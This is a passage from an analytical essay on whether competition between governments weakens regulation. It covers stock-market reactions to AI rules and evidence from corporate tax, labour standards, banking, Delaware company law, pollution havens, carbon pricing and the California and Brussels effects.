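The pattern of losses fits that explanation fairly well. During the day Nvidia, which designs AI chips, fell 9% and its rival AMD fell 15%. CoreWeave, which borrows heavily to build data centres and rents them out, fell 12%, and the price of insuring its debt against default reached a record. Amazon and Alphabet, which have other large businesses, lost only 2 to 2.5%. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk around 30% of the data centre capacity expected in 2028. Dan Ives, an analyst who is usually optimistic about technology, thought at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 planned AI data centres would be cancelled. He still expected the big technology companies to invest more than $1 trillion in 2027.

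The timing fits less well, because the election was on Tuesday but the heaviest selling came on Thursday. Oreskovic reports that shares rallied on Wednesday, while Reuters describes a broad fall in technology shares that day. Both could be right if the rest of the market rose. Remarks by Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, may have triggered Thursday's selling. She said on Wednesday that building in the United States would be harder and that every large data centre company was now thinking about building abroad.

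AI shares were also falling well before the vote. *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper* (Lang and Uberti, 2026) reported that Alphabet fell 13% in a day in late October after its search advertising slowed, and that Intel fell 29% the next day on a weak forecast. By Reuters' count, CoreWeave lost at least half its value between 6 October and 5 November, and the fall of about 18% that Oreskovic gives for the two days after the election explains only part of that loss. US interest rates had risen in late summer, which hurts companies that build with borrowed money, and investors were already asking whether AI spending would pay off. The election may well have made things worse, but nobody can say how much of the 5.5% fall it caused.

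Even the part that the election did cause is weak evidence of how investors react to safety rules. Investors feared that local anger over electricity and water would lead to limits on where companies can put data centres. Such limits directly reduce orders for chips. A duty to test a model or report incidents falls on the developer, and it would affect chip makers only if it delayed or reduced training. Share prices were also not available for every developer, since Anthropic, one of the largest, did not begin trading until 19 November.

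A smaller fall that September may be a closer comparison. After executives at AI companies called for slower AI development, the Nasdaq lost 0.6% on 14 September and Nvidia lost 3.4%, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). So investors do sell when they think AI might slow down. They may have doubted that anyone would act on the calls, in which case a binding law with the same aim could make share prices fall further.

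It is too early to tell whether any of this restrains the government, because the new Congress does not meet until January 2027 and has not had a chance to back down.

### Event studies of AI rules

Economists measure such reactions more carefully with an event study. They first estimate how a share normally moves with the market. If it usually moves 1.2% for every 1% move in the index, and the index falls 1% on the day of an announcement, the expected fall is 1.2%. If the share falls 3%, the remaining 1.8% is the abnormal return, which they attribute to the announcement. They can add up abnormal returns over several days to catch slow reactions.

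This method understates the effect of an AI rule if the rule also lowers the index used as the benchmark. In the example above, a rule lowered every AI company's share price by 10% and the index by 4%. An economist who assumed that these shares normally move one for one with the index would record an abnormal return of only −6%. Comparing the companies with similar ones in another country avoids some of this problem.

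Researchers have also run event studies of AI model releases. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compares how shares with high and low sensitivity to AI moved around releases by companies such as OpenAI and Google. If good news about AI raises the prices of the sensitive shares, a law that delayed releases should lower them, but the paper does not test this inference.

*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, examines share prices around April 2021, when the European Commission proposed the AI Act. Companies with both a deeper presence in the EU and faster hiring for AI earned higher returns on the announcement. The effect was stronger for companies with earlier experience of compliance, and neither size nor lobbying explained it. The paper concludes that investors value a company's knowledge of how to work under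 EU rules. The paper compares companies with one another, so the proposal may have lowered share prices on average, with experienced companies losing less. The proposal also predates ChatGPT, and investors in 2021 were not pricing duties on frontier AI developers.

Investors reacted much more strongly when Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that Italian companies with more exposure to generative AI did around 9% worse during the ban than those with less. A summary of the paper by the asset manager Mirova adds that smaller and younger companies suffered more. It also gives a lower figure, a loss of about 5.5% over twenty trading days, for a strategy of buying the most exposed shares and selling the least exposed.

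Either number seems large for a few weeks without a chatbot. Investors may have expected the ban to last, or to spread to other AI tools. Poorer information may also have caused some of the effect, since Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found in *The impact of generative AI on information processing* that analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. The losses fell on companies that used AI, while OpenAI had no listed shares. A government that blocks a model outright should expect complaints from its own businesses, which would not be cut off in the same way by a rule that leaves the model on sale.

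*EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), a paper from the Spanish research foundation Funcas, argues that the proposed delay to the AI Act would not bring investment into Europe. We would expect it to if strict rules were keeping investors out. According to the paper, Europe would still lack the capital and scale of its American and Chinese rivals, and it would have damaged its credibility as a rule-setter by announcing strict rules and then postponing them.

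## In which fields did competition between governments weaken rules?

In corporate tax, labour standards, finance and company law, there is evidence that governments cut taxes or loosened rules to attract or keep companies that were choosing where to record profits, place orders or register their head offices. These rules matter much more to such companies than to bond investors, who have little reason to read a country's labour code or company law. None of these cases involves AI, so they apply to AI developers only by analogy.

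### Corporate tax

The evidence is best for corporate tax, partly because rates are public and easy to compare. The worldwide average statutory rate (the percentage written into law, before any deductions) fell from about 40% in 1980 to under 24% in 2025, according to the Tax Foundation (2025), a Washington think tank that favours lower taxes. Most of the fall came before 2020. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that also coordinates international tax rules, puts the average at 28.0% in 2000, 21.5% in 2019 and 21.2% in 2026 (*Corporate Tax Statistics 2026*, 2026).

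Falling rates alone don't prove competition, because governments may simply have come to share the same ideas about tax. Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano (2008), in *Do countries compete over corporate tax rates?*, looked for competition in data on 21 countries from 1982 to 1999. They estimated how each government reacted to the rates that the others set. Much simplified, the equation is:

own rate this year = a + b × own rate last year + c × average rate elsewhere + other factors

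Suppose b is 0.5 and c is 0.3, and the other countries permanently cut their average rate by one percentage point. The government cuts its own rate by 0.3 points in the first year and another 0.15 in the second, and the rate eventually settles 0.6 points lower. An earlier draft by Devereux and the same colleagues gives a long-run response of about that size for countries whose rate was already below average. Countries above the average cut by around 1.6 points in all, about 0.3 of which came from being above it. The draft's results were much less robust when the model had governments respond to last year's rates instead of this year's.

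In their published article, Devereux and colleagues separate competition for profits, which depends on the statutory rate, from competition for investment, which depends on the tax on one more unit of capital after allowances. Governments competed over both, but they responded to one another only if they had no capital controls. This is probably the most convincing result, because a fashion for low taxes should have spread to countries with controls too. The article concludes that lifting capital controls made competition more intense, and that this explained almost all of the fall in rates.

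Some governments have said openly that they compete on corporate tax. In 2010 Britain's coalition government announced that it wanted the most competitive corporate tax in the G20, and it cut the rate from 28% to 20% over that parliament (Devereux, *Tax Competition*).

The estimates are uncertain, partly because the average tax rate among other countries is nearly the same whichever country is being studied. This makes it hard for a regression to distinguish a reaction to rivals from a trend that all countries share (Devereux and Loretz, 2012, *What do we know about corporate tax competition?*). One later study addressed this problem by giving nearby countries more weight and allowing for shocks common to all countries in a given year, and found a long-run effect of similar size. The evidence also comes mostly from the European Union, where small countries seem to have led the cuts in tax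 rates. There is less support for the theory that large countries lead.

A bigger objection is that governments kept collecting corporate tax. It brought in 3.5% of national income on average in 2023, and in low-income jurisdictions it rose from 0.8% in 2000 to 3.1%. Many governments cut the rate but also removed deductions, and profits grew. The simplest models of tax competition predict that the tax on mobile capital will fall to zero, and nothing like that has happened. Competition may still have cost governments a lot of revenue, since nobody knows how much they would have collected without it.

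### Moving profits without moving anything else

Suppose a company earns $100 million in a country with a 25% tax rate. It transfers its patents to a subsidiary in a country with no corporate tax, and the subsidiary charges it $80 million a year to use them. The company now reports a profit of $20 million at home and pays $5 million in tax instead of $25 million, though its factory, staff and customers have not moved.

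Devereux and Loretz point out that a small tax haven cannot realistically house much of the world's capital, which needs a physical location, but can attract a large share of the profit. This is why very small havens can worry the governments of much larger countries. Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that multinationals shifted 36% of the profits they made outside their home countries to havens in 2015. Such estimates are controversial. Jennifer Blouin and Leslie Robinson argued that some estimates based on US data count the same income more than once, and they found much smaller losses of tax revenue after correcting for this.

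High profits in places with few employees are another sign of profit shifting. The OECD's *Corporate tax revenues rise as global corporate tax rates continue to stabilise* (2025) reports that median profit per employee in "investment hubs" was 18.1% lower in 2022 than in 2017, though still well above the level elsewhere. The pandemic may have distorted the 2022 figures, and some of the OECD's indicators of mismatch between profits and economic activity have since risen slightly.

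Tax also affects real investment, and Devereux cites plenty of evidence that multinationals consider it when they choose locations. But governments seem to have competed harder for reported profits. An earlier study of rich countries found that statutory rates fell while the effective tax on an extra unit of investment stayed roughly stable. We would expect this if governments were more worried about companies shifting profits abroad than about losing factories.

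Governments can lose more revenue from reacting to one another's tax cuts than from the original cut. The United States cut its federal corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% in 2017. *Tax Spillovers from U.S. Corporate Income Tax Reform* (Beer, Klemm and Matheson, 2018) estimated that other countries would lose 1.6% to 4.5% of their tax revenue from multinationals if they left their own policies alone, and 5.2% to 13.5% if they responded as they had in the past.

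### The global minimum tax

In October 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for multinational groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million. The calculation, done country by country, is roughly:

top-up tax = (15% − effective tax rate) × (profit − an allowance for payroll and physical assets)

Under the 15% global minimum tax, a group that has €100 million of profit in a haven, taxed there at 5%, and no staff or buildings there owes another €10 million. The haven can collect this itself. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can, and failing that, other countries where the group operates can. Refusing to tax the profit no longer helps the haven much, because another government will take the money. The allowance for staff and buildings still lets countries compete to some extent for real offices and factories.

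The United States never adopted these rules. In 2025 Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that taxed American companies in ways it considered unfair. It dropped the proposal after the G7 agreed in June to exempt groups with a US parent from the two backstops, which let other countries collect the tax that a haven does not. Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026) explains that the G7 reasoned that US law already taxed domestic and foreign profits robustly enough. The wider group of countries accepted the exemption on 5 January 2026, though Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax* noted that they would need time to write it into their own laws.

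The minimum tax still partly covers American companies. According to Grant Thornton's *OECD side-by-side Pillar 2*, they owe any top-up tax that a country charges on profits reported there, and the full rules apply to them for 2024 and 2025. A US company with lightly taxed profits in Ireland therefore pays the Irish top-up. If it reports them in a haven with no top-up tax, other countries can no longer collect the difference, though the company may owe something under US law. In *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, written for a campaign group against tax havens, Milin and Georges (2026) still prefer this arrangement to abandoning the minimum tax. A powerful government's threat weakened the agreement, and no company had to leave any country.

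So far the tax seems to have raised a good deal of money without driving many companies away. Ireland expects €5 billion from it next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term (The Irish Times, *OECD 'top-up' corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year*, 2026). Guernsey's treasury lead told the Financial Times that fewer than 10% of multinationals were moving out because of the higher tax (quoted in Speck, *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, 2026). Saudi Arabia will start charging a 15% top-up in January 2027 (Ata, *Saudi Arabia to introduce 15% minimum tax on multinational companies from 2027*, 2026).

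The OECD compared companies just above the €750 million threshold, which had to pay the global minimum tax, with companies just below it, which didn't. A summary on a Chinese financial site, CFi.CN's *全球最低税首年增收超千亿美元 未影响就业与投资* (2026), reports that the companies subject to the tax paid a higher effective rate but showed no clear fall in investment or jobs. It reports that governments gained €79 billion to €109 billion in extra revenue in 2024.

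One year is a short time in which to observe how companies react. John Vella, an Oxford tax specialist whom Speck also quotes, expects them to wait to see how the rules settle before they respond. Speck wonders whether governments will compete through other tax incentives instead.

### Labour standards

Labour standards resemble AI safety rules more than tax rates do, because they restrict what a company may do. *A race to the bottom in labor standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2013) applied much the same method to labour standards in 135 countries over 17 years. When standards fell in other countries, a country's own standards tended to fall too. The link appeared in both rich and developing countries, and was more evident in how governments enforced their labour laws than in the laws themselves.

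That difference is plausible because repealing the right to strike takes a vote in parliament, which trade unions and foreign customers will notice, while a labour ministry can send out fewer inspectors without announcing it. If AI rules followed the same pattern, researchers who compared only the text of safety laws would miss most of the weakening.

The study shows that countries' standards move together. The same positive link would make standards rise in one country when they rose in others, so it leads to a race to the bottom only when the overall trend is downward.

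The index, built by Layna Mosley, who also interviewed bond investors, covers collective rights such as forming unions and bargaining. Janz and Messerschmidt cite several researchers, including Davies and Vadlamannati themselves, who warn against treating it as a measure of working conditions in general. A country could restrict unions while making its factories safer, and the index would show only a decline. This matters for the comparison with AI because factory safety is much more like AI safety than collective bargaining is.

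Theory also does not clearly predict a race to the bottom. Im and McLaren (2021) built a model in which stronger labour rights can only discourage multinationals, which should favour such a race, but the effect of globalisation was still ambiguous. Stronger rights also transfer income from foreign companies to local workers, so a government with more foreign companies has more to gain from strengthening them. Their preliminary tests found no strong evidence of an effect in either direction. On balance, Davies and Vadlamannati provide reasonable evidence that governments watch one another's labour practices, but it is weaker than the evidence on tax.

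### London, New York and the Basel accords

Before the financial crisis of 2008, Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) was known for its "light touch" regulation. It was legally required to consider the country's competitive position when it made rules. New York's politicians worried that their city was falling behind. In a 2007 report for the city's mayor, Michael Bloomberg, and Senator Charles Schumer, the consultancy McKinsey warned that New York could lose its place as the leading financial centre within ten years, and described the British regulator's approach as better.

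FSA chairman Adair Turner told members of parliament that politicians had pressed the regulator to regulate lightly and that this had been a mistake, according to *FSA chair blames government for light-touch regulation*. He also said in a speech that debate before the crisis had been more about London's competitiveness than about whether poor regulation might cause a crisis, according to Financial Planning Today's *FSA's Lord Turner brutally honest about failure of banking regulation*. As head of a regulator that had just failed, Turner had a motive to blame politicians. But he had little record of his own to defend, because he had become chairman only in September 2008, and he admitted that the regulator's own philosophy had also been wrong.

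Before it collapsed, Lehman Brothers used a difference between American and English law to make its debts look smaller at the end of each quarter. In transactions called Repo 105, it handed over securities for cash, promised to buy them back a few days later, and recorded the deal as a sale. To do this, it wanted a lawyer's opinion that the deal really was a sale. The examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court reported that Lehman could not get one from an American law firm, so it got one under English law and ran the transactions through its London subsidiary. By the middle of 2008, they were taking about $50 billion off its balance sheet. Britain had not changed its law to attract this business, so the case is evidence that financial deals move easily between countries, but not that governments were competing to weaken their rules.

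It is hard to say how much the rivalry contributed to the crisis. Many regulators believed that banks could judge their own risks, and they might have been just as lenient without a rival across the Atlantic. Countries with no prospect of becoming major financial centres also had banking crises.

Governments had already tried to limit this kind of competition with the Basel accords. In the 1980s American regulators wanted banks to hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. American banks objected that foreign rivals with less capital, especially Japanese ones, could lend more cheaply. In January 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on a common standard. Other countries then had reason to fear that the two would apply it to any foreign bank that wanted to operate in New York or London. A committee of central banks and supervisors from the main financial powers, meeting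 in Basel, adopted a wider agreement the following year:

capital ≥ 8% × risk-weighted assets

An ordinary company loan counted in full, so $100 million of these loans required $8 million of capital. Home mortgages counted at half their value, so the same amount of them required $4 million. A bank could no longer gain much by persuading its own government to accept less capital than the minimum.

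Competition continued under Basel II, agreed in 2004, which let large banks use their own models to work out how risky their assets were and so gave them a way to reduce the capital they needed. After the financial crisis, *The Turner Review* called for more capital of better quality, and Basel III, agreed in 2010, raised the requirements. But each country has to write the standards into its own rules and can delay doing so, so a shared minimum reduces competitive pressure only while governments expect the largest countries to keep to it. In January 2025 the Bank of England postponed the last part of Basel III by a year, to January 2027, because it wanted to see what the United States would do.

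### Delaware

An American company can register in any state, wherever it operates, and that state's law governs relations between its managers and shareholders. To move its registration, it generally needs a board decision, a shareholder vote and some paperwork. About two thirds of the 500 largest US companies have chosen Delaware, a state of around a million people, and the fees and taxes they pay for this make up around a quarter of its general revenue.

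Delaware won many of its company registrations from New Jersey. In 1913 New Jersey's governor, Woodrow Wilson, signed strict laws against monopolies, and companies began to register in Delaware instead. New Jersey repealed most of the laws within a few years, but the companies did not come back. This is one of the clearest cases of a government losing companies because of a rule, though New Jersey lost only registrations and the revenue from them.

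Scholars have long disputed whether competition between US states made company law worse. William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in 1974 that because managers choose where their companies register, states compete by giving managers more freedom at shareholders' expense. He called this a "race for the bottom" and wanted federal minimum standards. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that if Delaware's law let managers cheat investors, investors would pay less for the shares of Delaware companies. Those companies would find it more expensive to raise money, and their cheap shares would attract takeover bidders who might replace the managers. Winter concluded that managers would therefore prefer a state whose law investors trusted, and that competition would improve the law.

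Roberta Romano's 1985 event study found that share prices tended to rise around the time that companies changed their state of incorporation, which counts against Cary's argument. But companies often move as part of a larger plan, such as a series of acquisitions, and investors may have been welcoming the plan rather than the move. Robert Daines later found that Delaware companies were worth somewhat more than others, but Guhan Subramanian found that the difference had largely disappeared by the late 1990s. Lucian Bebchuk took a position in between, arguing that competition works badly where managers have a lot to gain personally, such as in rules on takeover defences.

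Winter's argument is less reassuring for AI than for company law. It works for company law because the shareholders harmed by a bad law also set the share price. If an AI model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, most of the harm falls on people who own no shares in the developer. Investors would mark the shares down only for the damage they expected the company to pay for.

The recent dispute began in January 2024, when a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla. Musk told other companies not to register in the state, and Tesla's shareholders voted that June to move to Texas. As other companies talked of leaving, lawyers named the trend "DExit". Delaware enacted SB 21 in March 2025, less than six weeks after the bill was introduced. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds SB 21!* (2026) describes the law as an attempt to counter any idea that a wave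 of companies was leaving.

The law made it harder to challenge deals in which a director or controlling shareholder has a conflict of interest. Most deals with a controlling shareholder are now protected in court if either a committee of independent directors or a majority of the votes cast by the other shareholders approves them. Judges had previously expected both. The law also limited the company records that shareholders can demand. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of DGCL Amendments Adopted as SB 21* (2026) reports that the state's highest court unanimously upheld the changes in February 2026.

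The same court had also restored Musk's pay package. Bloomberg Government's *Delaware High Court Seals Musk-Induced Corporate Law Power Shift* (2026) reads the rulings as a sign that the judges wanted to protect the state's reputation with business, and Fenwick's *Open for Business* (2026) gives a similar account. Judges do not usually say they decided a case to keep companies in the state, so their motive is harder to establish than the legislature's motive for SB 21. Some lawyers also thought the earlier court decisions had gone too far. But the legislature acted when only a few well-known companies had left, as might be expected of a government that depended on the rest.

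### Why these rules were easy to escape

In the clearest of these cases, a company moved only a patent, a contract or its registration, and kept its engineers, buildings and customers where they were. In the relocation formula given earlier, M, the cost of moving, was therefore close to zero, and the company did not have to give up A, the value of its location. It gained from moving once the rule cost it more than a small amount.

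For competition to weaken a rule, moving also had to free the company from it. A patent owned in Bermuda reduced the tax due elsewhere, and a company registered in Texas is outside Delaware's company law. The minimum tax left profits as easy to move as before but let other governments tax them after they had been shifted. Havens then began to charge the tax themselves, and Guernsey's government says that most multinationals have stayed.

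Labour standards fit the pattern less well, because a factory is expensive to move. But many clothing brands own no factories and buy from contractors, so they can place next season's order in another country at little cost. This may partly explain why governments competed over enforcement.

An AI developer could move its registration about as cheaply as Tesla did, but it would escape only the rules that depend on where a company is registered.

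## In which fields did strict rules survive or spread?

Factories are much harder to move than patents or registrations. Rich countries have regulated factory pollution strictly since the 1970s, and most of the factories stayed. California's car standards and the European Union's data protection law spread to places whose voters had no say in them. These cases are the best evidence against the idea of a golden straitjacket, but in most of them some production or investment went elsewhere. Like the cases in the last section, they bear on AI only by analogy.

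### Did dirty industry leave?

The pollution haven hypothesis is the claim that strict environmental rules push dirty industry towards countries with lax ones. Jaffe, Peterson and colleagues (1995), in *Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, reviewed more than a hundred potentially relevant studies and found little evidence of a large effect. Most estimates for trade and plant location were small, statistically insignificant or fragile. In one study of 78 industries, rising pollution costs went with falling net exports only when the sample was limited to manufacturing. Excluding chemicals from that sample strengthened the link, which is odd because chemical companies had some of the highest pollution costs.

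Mexico was an obvious destination for companies wanting to escape American pollution rules, since it was next door and had laxer ones. But Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger found that an industry's pollution-control costs made no significant difference to US imports from Mexico in 1987, or to activity in the factories along the border. How much labour the industry used mattered far more. However, a US government survey found that some furniture makers had moved from California to Mexico after the state tightened its limits on pollution from paints and solvents.

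The effects are probably small because the rules cost most companies little. In 1991 pollution control cost American manufacturers 0.62% of the value of their shipments, and between 1.3% and 1.8% in paper, chemicals, metals and oil refining. By moving to a country with no pollution rules, a company with $10 billion in sales would save about $62 million a year at the average rate, or $180 million at the refiners' rate. That saving is c in the relocation formula given earlier, and a modest advantage in transport or skilled labour at the present site (A) would outweigh it.

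Jaffe and colleagues add that other rich countries had rules nearly as strict. Multinationals were also reluctant to build dirtier plants in poor countries, especially after the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India. But the studies had poor data on how strict each country's rules were, and only two allowed for the delays and lawsuits that come with regulation.

The rules could also be expensive for a country even if few companies left. According to one model in the review, they slowed American growth by about 0.2 percentage points a year between 1974 and 1985.

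### The effect that the usual method missed

Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, argued that earlier studies had found little effect of environmental regulation on trade partly because many of them compared different industries at a single point in time. Such comparisons mix any effect of regulation with other reasons for trade. For example, the United States buys goods from polluting industries in Canada largely because Canada has forests and minerals, and goods from cleaner industries in Mexico largely because labour there is cheap.

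Their other objection is to how researchers measure strictness, which is usually by an industry's spending on pollution control as a share of its value added (roughly its sales minus the materials it buys). Suppose an industry has two branches of equal size that spend 1% and 5%, for an average of 3%. Stricter rules raise these figures to 1.5% and 7.5%. The dirty branch then closes, and its customers buy from Mexico instead. The industry's average is now 1.5%, half the original figure. A researcher would see imports rising while pollution costs fell, and might conclude that strict rules keep production at home.

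Levinson and Taylor used data on 132 manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986 and compared each industry with itself over time, which removes anything that hardly changes in a decade, such as Canada's forests. Simplified, their equation is:

net imports / US shipments = a × (pollution control costs / value added) + b × tariff + industry effect + year effect

To deal with the measurement problem, they replaced each industry's reported costs with costs predicted from incomes in the states where it operated and pollution from other industries there. Both should affect how strict a state's rules are but shouldn't depend on the industry's own trade. With this correction, *a* increased from 0.064 to 0.144 for Mexico and from 0.53 to 0.79 for Canada.

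In the average industry, pollution costs as a share of value added rose by 0.64 percentage points over the period, and shipments were worth $15.6 billion a year. For Mexico, the predicted effect is 0.144 × 0.0064 × $15.6 billion, or about $14 million a year in extra net imports, while total trade in that industry's goods grew by $154 million. For Canada, the predicted effect is $79 million, while trade grew by $601 million. The predicted effect of regulation is therefore equal to about a tenth of the growth in trade.

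The effect was much larger in the twenty industries whose costs rose most. In those industries, the extra net imports from Mexico came to $82 million, compared with trade growth of $143 million. The extra net imports from Canada came to $453 million, compared with trade growth of $595 million.

The estimates for these twenty are less reliable, as Levinson and Taylor acknowledge, because they apply an average relationship to extreme cases. Their predictors of pollution costs also failed one standard validity test. Canada is an unlikely pollution haven too, since the earlier review found that its standards and costs were similar to American ones, so some of the production may have gone there because it was the next-best producer. Still, the study makes it hard to maintain that pollution rules had no effect on trade.

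### Small effects, with two explanations

By 2017 researchers had hundreds more studies and much better data on individual plants. Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*, concluded that strict rules have a small short-run effect on trade, jobs and plant location, concentrated in a few energy-hungry industries. American manufacturing plants spent about 0.4% of turnover on complying with environmental rules in 2005, and plants in paper, steel and oil refining spent about 1%. Environmental rules matter less than transport, raw materials, the quality of local workers, being near customers and suppliers, and the money a company has already sunk in a plant.

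These other costs differ much less between neighbouring counties than between countries. One study in the review covered New York State in the 1980s, when some counties had to apply much stricter air pollution rules than others. The strict counties attracted 63% fewer relocating plants. This fits the relocation formula, because a company that moves to the next county keeps most of its suppliers and customers. It gives up little of A, so even a modest saving can justify the move.

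Studies of investment between countries have found mixed results. One found that American multinationals favoured countries with lax enforcement, rather than countries with lax rules on paper. This resembles the pattern in labour standards.

Dechezleprêtre and Sato suggest that politicians worry so much about such small effects because companies have a reason to exaggerate them. A company that closes a plant because demand has shifted to Asia can blame regulation and may get weaker rules as a result.

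The other explanation amounts to regulatory chill, in which governments may set weak rules for the industries most likely to leave. The small effects in this literature are therefore good evidence that companies stayed under the rules governments adopted, but weaker evidence of how they would have responded to rules governments were afraid to adopt.

### Carbon prices

The EU's emissions trading system illustrates both explanations. Since 2005, power stations and large factories have needed a tradable permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The rule applies only to emissions inside the participating countries, so a steelmaker can escape it by producing elsewhere. Economists call the resulting shift of emissions carbon leakage.

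*Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer, Martin, Muûls and colleagues, 2024) found that the EU Emissions Trading System cut regulated manufacturers' emissions by 14% to 16%, with no detectable fall in their output or move to outsourcing. An OECD chapter, *The European Union Emissions Trading System and its economic and environmental impacts*, puts the cut at 10% between 2005 and 2012 and describes the economic effects as insignificant or positive. Dechezleprêtre co-wrote the study behind that chapter, so it isn't fully independent of the 2017 review. Clean Energy Wire's *Little evidence of investment leakage due to EU emissions trade* reports that the vast majority of German companies in the system did not invest more outside the EU because of the carbon price.

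But the companies most likely to leave did not pay the full price, because the EU gives free permits to companies at risk of moving their investment abroad (D'Arcangelo and Galeotti 2022). Ralf Martin and several co-authors interviewed managers about how likely they were to relocate, and concluded in 2014 that the EU was giving away many more permits than it needed to. Their evidence suggests that most of these companies would have stayed anyway, as in the bluffing example earlier. Because of the free permits, nobody has really tested how heavy industry would respond to paying in full.

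Newer evidence is a little less reassuring. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, a 2026 systematic review, reports that studies of actual outcomes find leakage through particular channels, including investment leaving the EU system. Since January 2026 the EU has been introducing a charge on the carbon emitted in making imported goods such as steel and cement, while phasing out free permits for the same industries. A steelmaker that moves abroad will then still face a carbon price on what it sells in Europe. Bundesbank's *Climate policy is costly for firms* (2026) found that these changes had measurably hurt regulated companies' finances, though apparently by a manageable amount.

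### The California effect

Car standards apply to the cars sold in a market, wherever they are built, so a carmaker cannot escape them by moving its plants. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel used California's car standards to argue that trade can make rules stricter, which he called the California effect.

California had bad smog and began regulating car exhaust in the 1960s, before the federal government did. In 1967 Congress stopped other states from setting their own standards for new cars but let California ask for permission to go further, and from 1977 other states could copy California's rules. In 1990 Congress raised the national standard to roughly California's level, and California tightened its own again. In 1994 a group of eastern states wanted the new California standards too.

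The standards also influenced Europe. German carmakers sold many cars in California, so they already knew how to fit catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases. When the European Community argued over emission limits in the 1980s, German carmakers had less to fear from strict ones than French and Italian makers of small cars did. Vogel argues that companies which have already paid to meet a strict rule may want their competitors to face it too. ICCT (2017), a briefing from a research group on transport emissions, also treats the later adoption of similar standards elsewhere as part of how early standards affect competitiveness.

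Californians buy about a tenth of the new cars sold in the United States, too many for most manufacturers to give up. Vogel did not expect strict rules of every kind to spread this way. His argument works much better for rules about products than for rules about how they are made, because a country can easily turn away a car that pollutes too much but usually cannot see how the car was made.

Much of the spread of California's standards depended on Congress and state legislatures, not on market size alone, because for years manufacturers built one version of a car for California and another for the other 49 states. The industry split in 2019, when Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed to follow a Californian compromise on emissions while General Motors and Toyota sided with the Trump administration against the state. The spread also depended on federal permission. In June 2025 Congress and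 President Trump revoked the permission for California's plan to end sales of most new petrol cars by 2035, and California sued. So a higher level of government may still overturn a rule that companies can't escape by moving.

### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argued in a 2012 article and a 2020 book that the EU often regulates the world without asking other governments to act. Companies that want to sell in Europe adapt to its rules and then find it cheaper to follow them everywhere. She called this the Brussels effect. Unlike in Vogel's account, companies can change their practices even in countries where the law stays the same, although Bradford thinks they may then lobby at home for similar laws.

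Bradford gives five conditions for strict rules to spread. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on how organisations collect and use personal data, illustrates all of them.

- The market must be large. The EU has about 450 million fairly rich consumers, and Facebook earned roughly a quarter of its revenue in Europe when the law took effect in 2018. Leaving would have cost it far more than complying.
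- The government must be able to enforce the rule. Each EU country has a data protection authority, and fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. Enforcement has been uneven, and critics accused the Irish authority, which supervises many American technology companies, of being slow. In 2023 it fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion.
- The rule must be stricter than other countries' rules. The United States had no general federal privacy law, so a company could usually satisfy American law by following the European one, while the reverse was not true.
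- The thing regulated must be unable to move, which Bradford calls an inelastic target. The GDPR protects people in the EU, whatever the location of the company that serves them. Facebook could move its servers or its headquarters, but not its European users.
- The company must find it costly to treat markets differently, which she calls non-divisibility. Microsoft extended the law's main rights to its customers worldwide in 2018. Facebook changed its contracts with about 1.5 billion users outside Europe so that the GDPR would not cover them, though it said it would offer everyone the same privacy controls.

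The Facebook case suggests that Bradford's fifth condition is the least likely to hold, because software companies can often tell where a user is and change the terms accordingly. The first four conditions may be enough for a strict rule to survive in Europe, but without the fifth it might not spread.

Other governments copied the GDPR. Brazil, for example, passed a similar law in 2018. Some governments had a reason to do so unrelated to companies standardising their products, because the EU lets personal data flow most freely to countries whose protections it considers adequate. The GDPR survived the threat of exit for seven years, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening parts of it to help European business.

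### Did the GDPR drive investment away?

No large technology company left Europe over the GDPR, but investors in young companies could put their money elsewhere. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared venture funding in the EU with funding in the United States and the rest of the world, before and after the law took effect in May 2018. EU companies made fewer deals and raised less money relative to the others after the law took effect. This relative decline was much smaller in the two years between the law's adoption in April 2016 and its rollout. The decline was largest for companies that were newer, worked with data or sold to consumers, as we would expect if the GDPR caused it.

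The relative fall in investment was 36%, according to AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished In The Wake Of GDPR*. An early draft from 2018, which covered only the first few months, estimated 17.6% fewer deals a week and 39.6% less money in the average deal. The estimates depend on the period and the measure, but all are large.

The GDPR also binds American companies that sell in Europe, but a new company usually sells at home first. A start-up in Boston can ignore European law until it is big enough to afford the lawyers, while one in Berlin has to comply from the beginning. A rule based on where a company sells can therefore put local companies at a disadvantage, even though moving their head offices would not help them.

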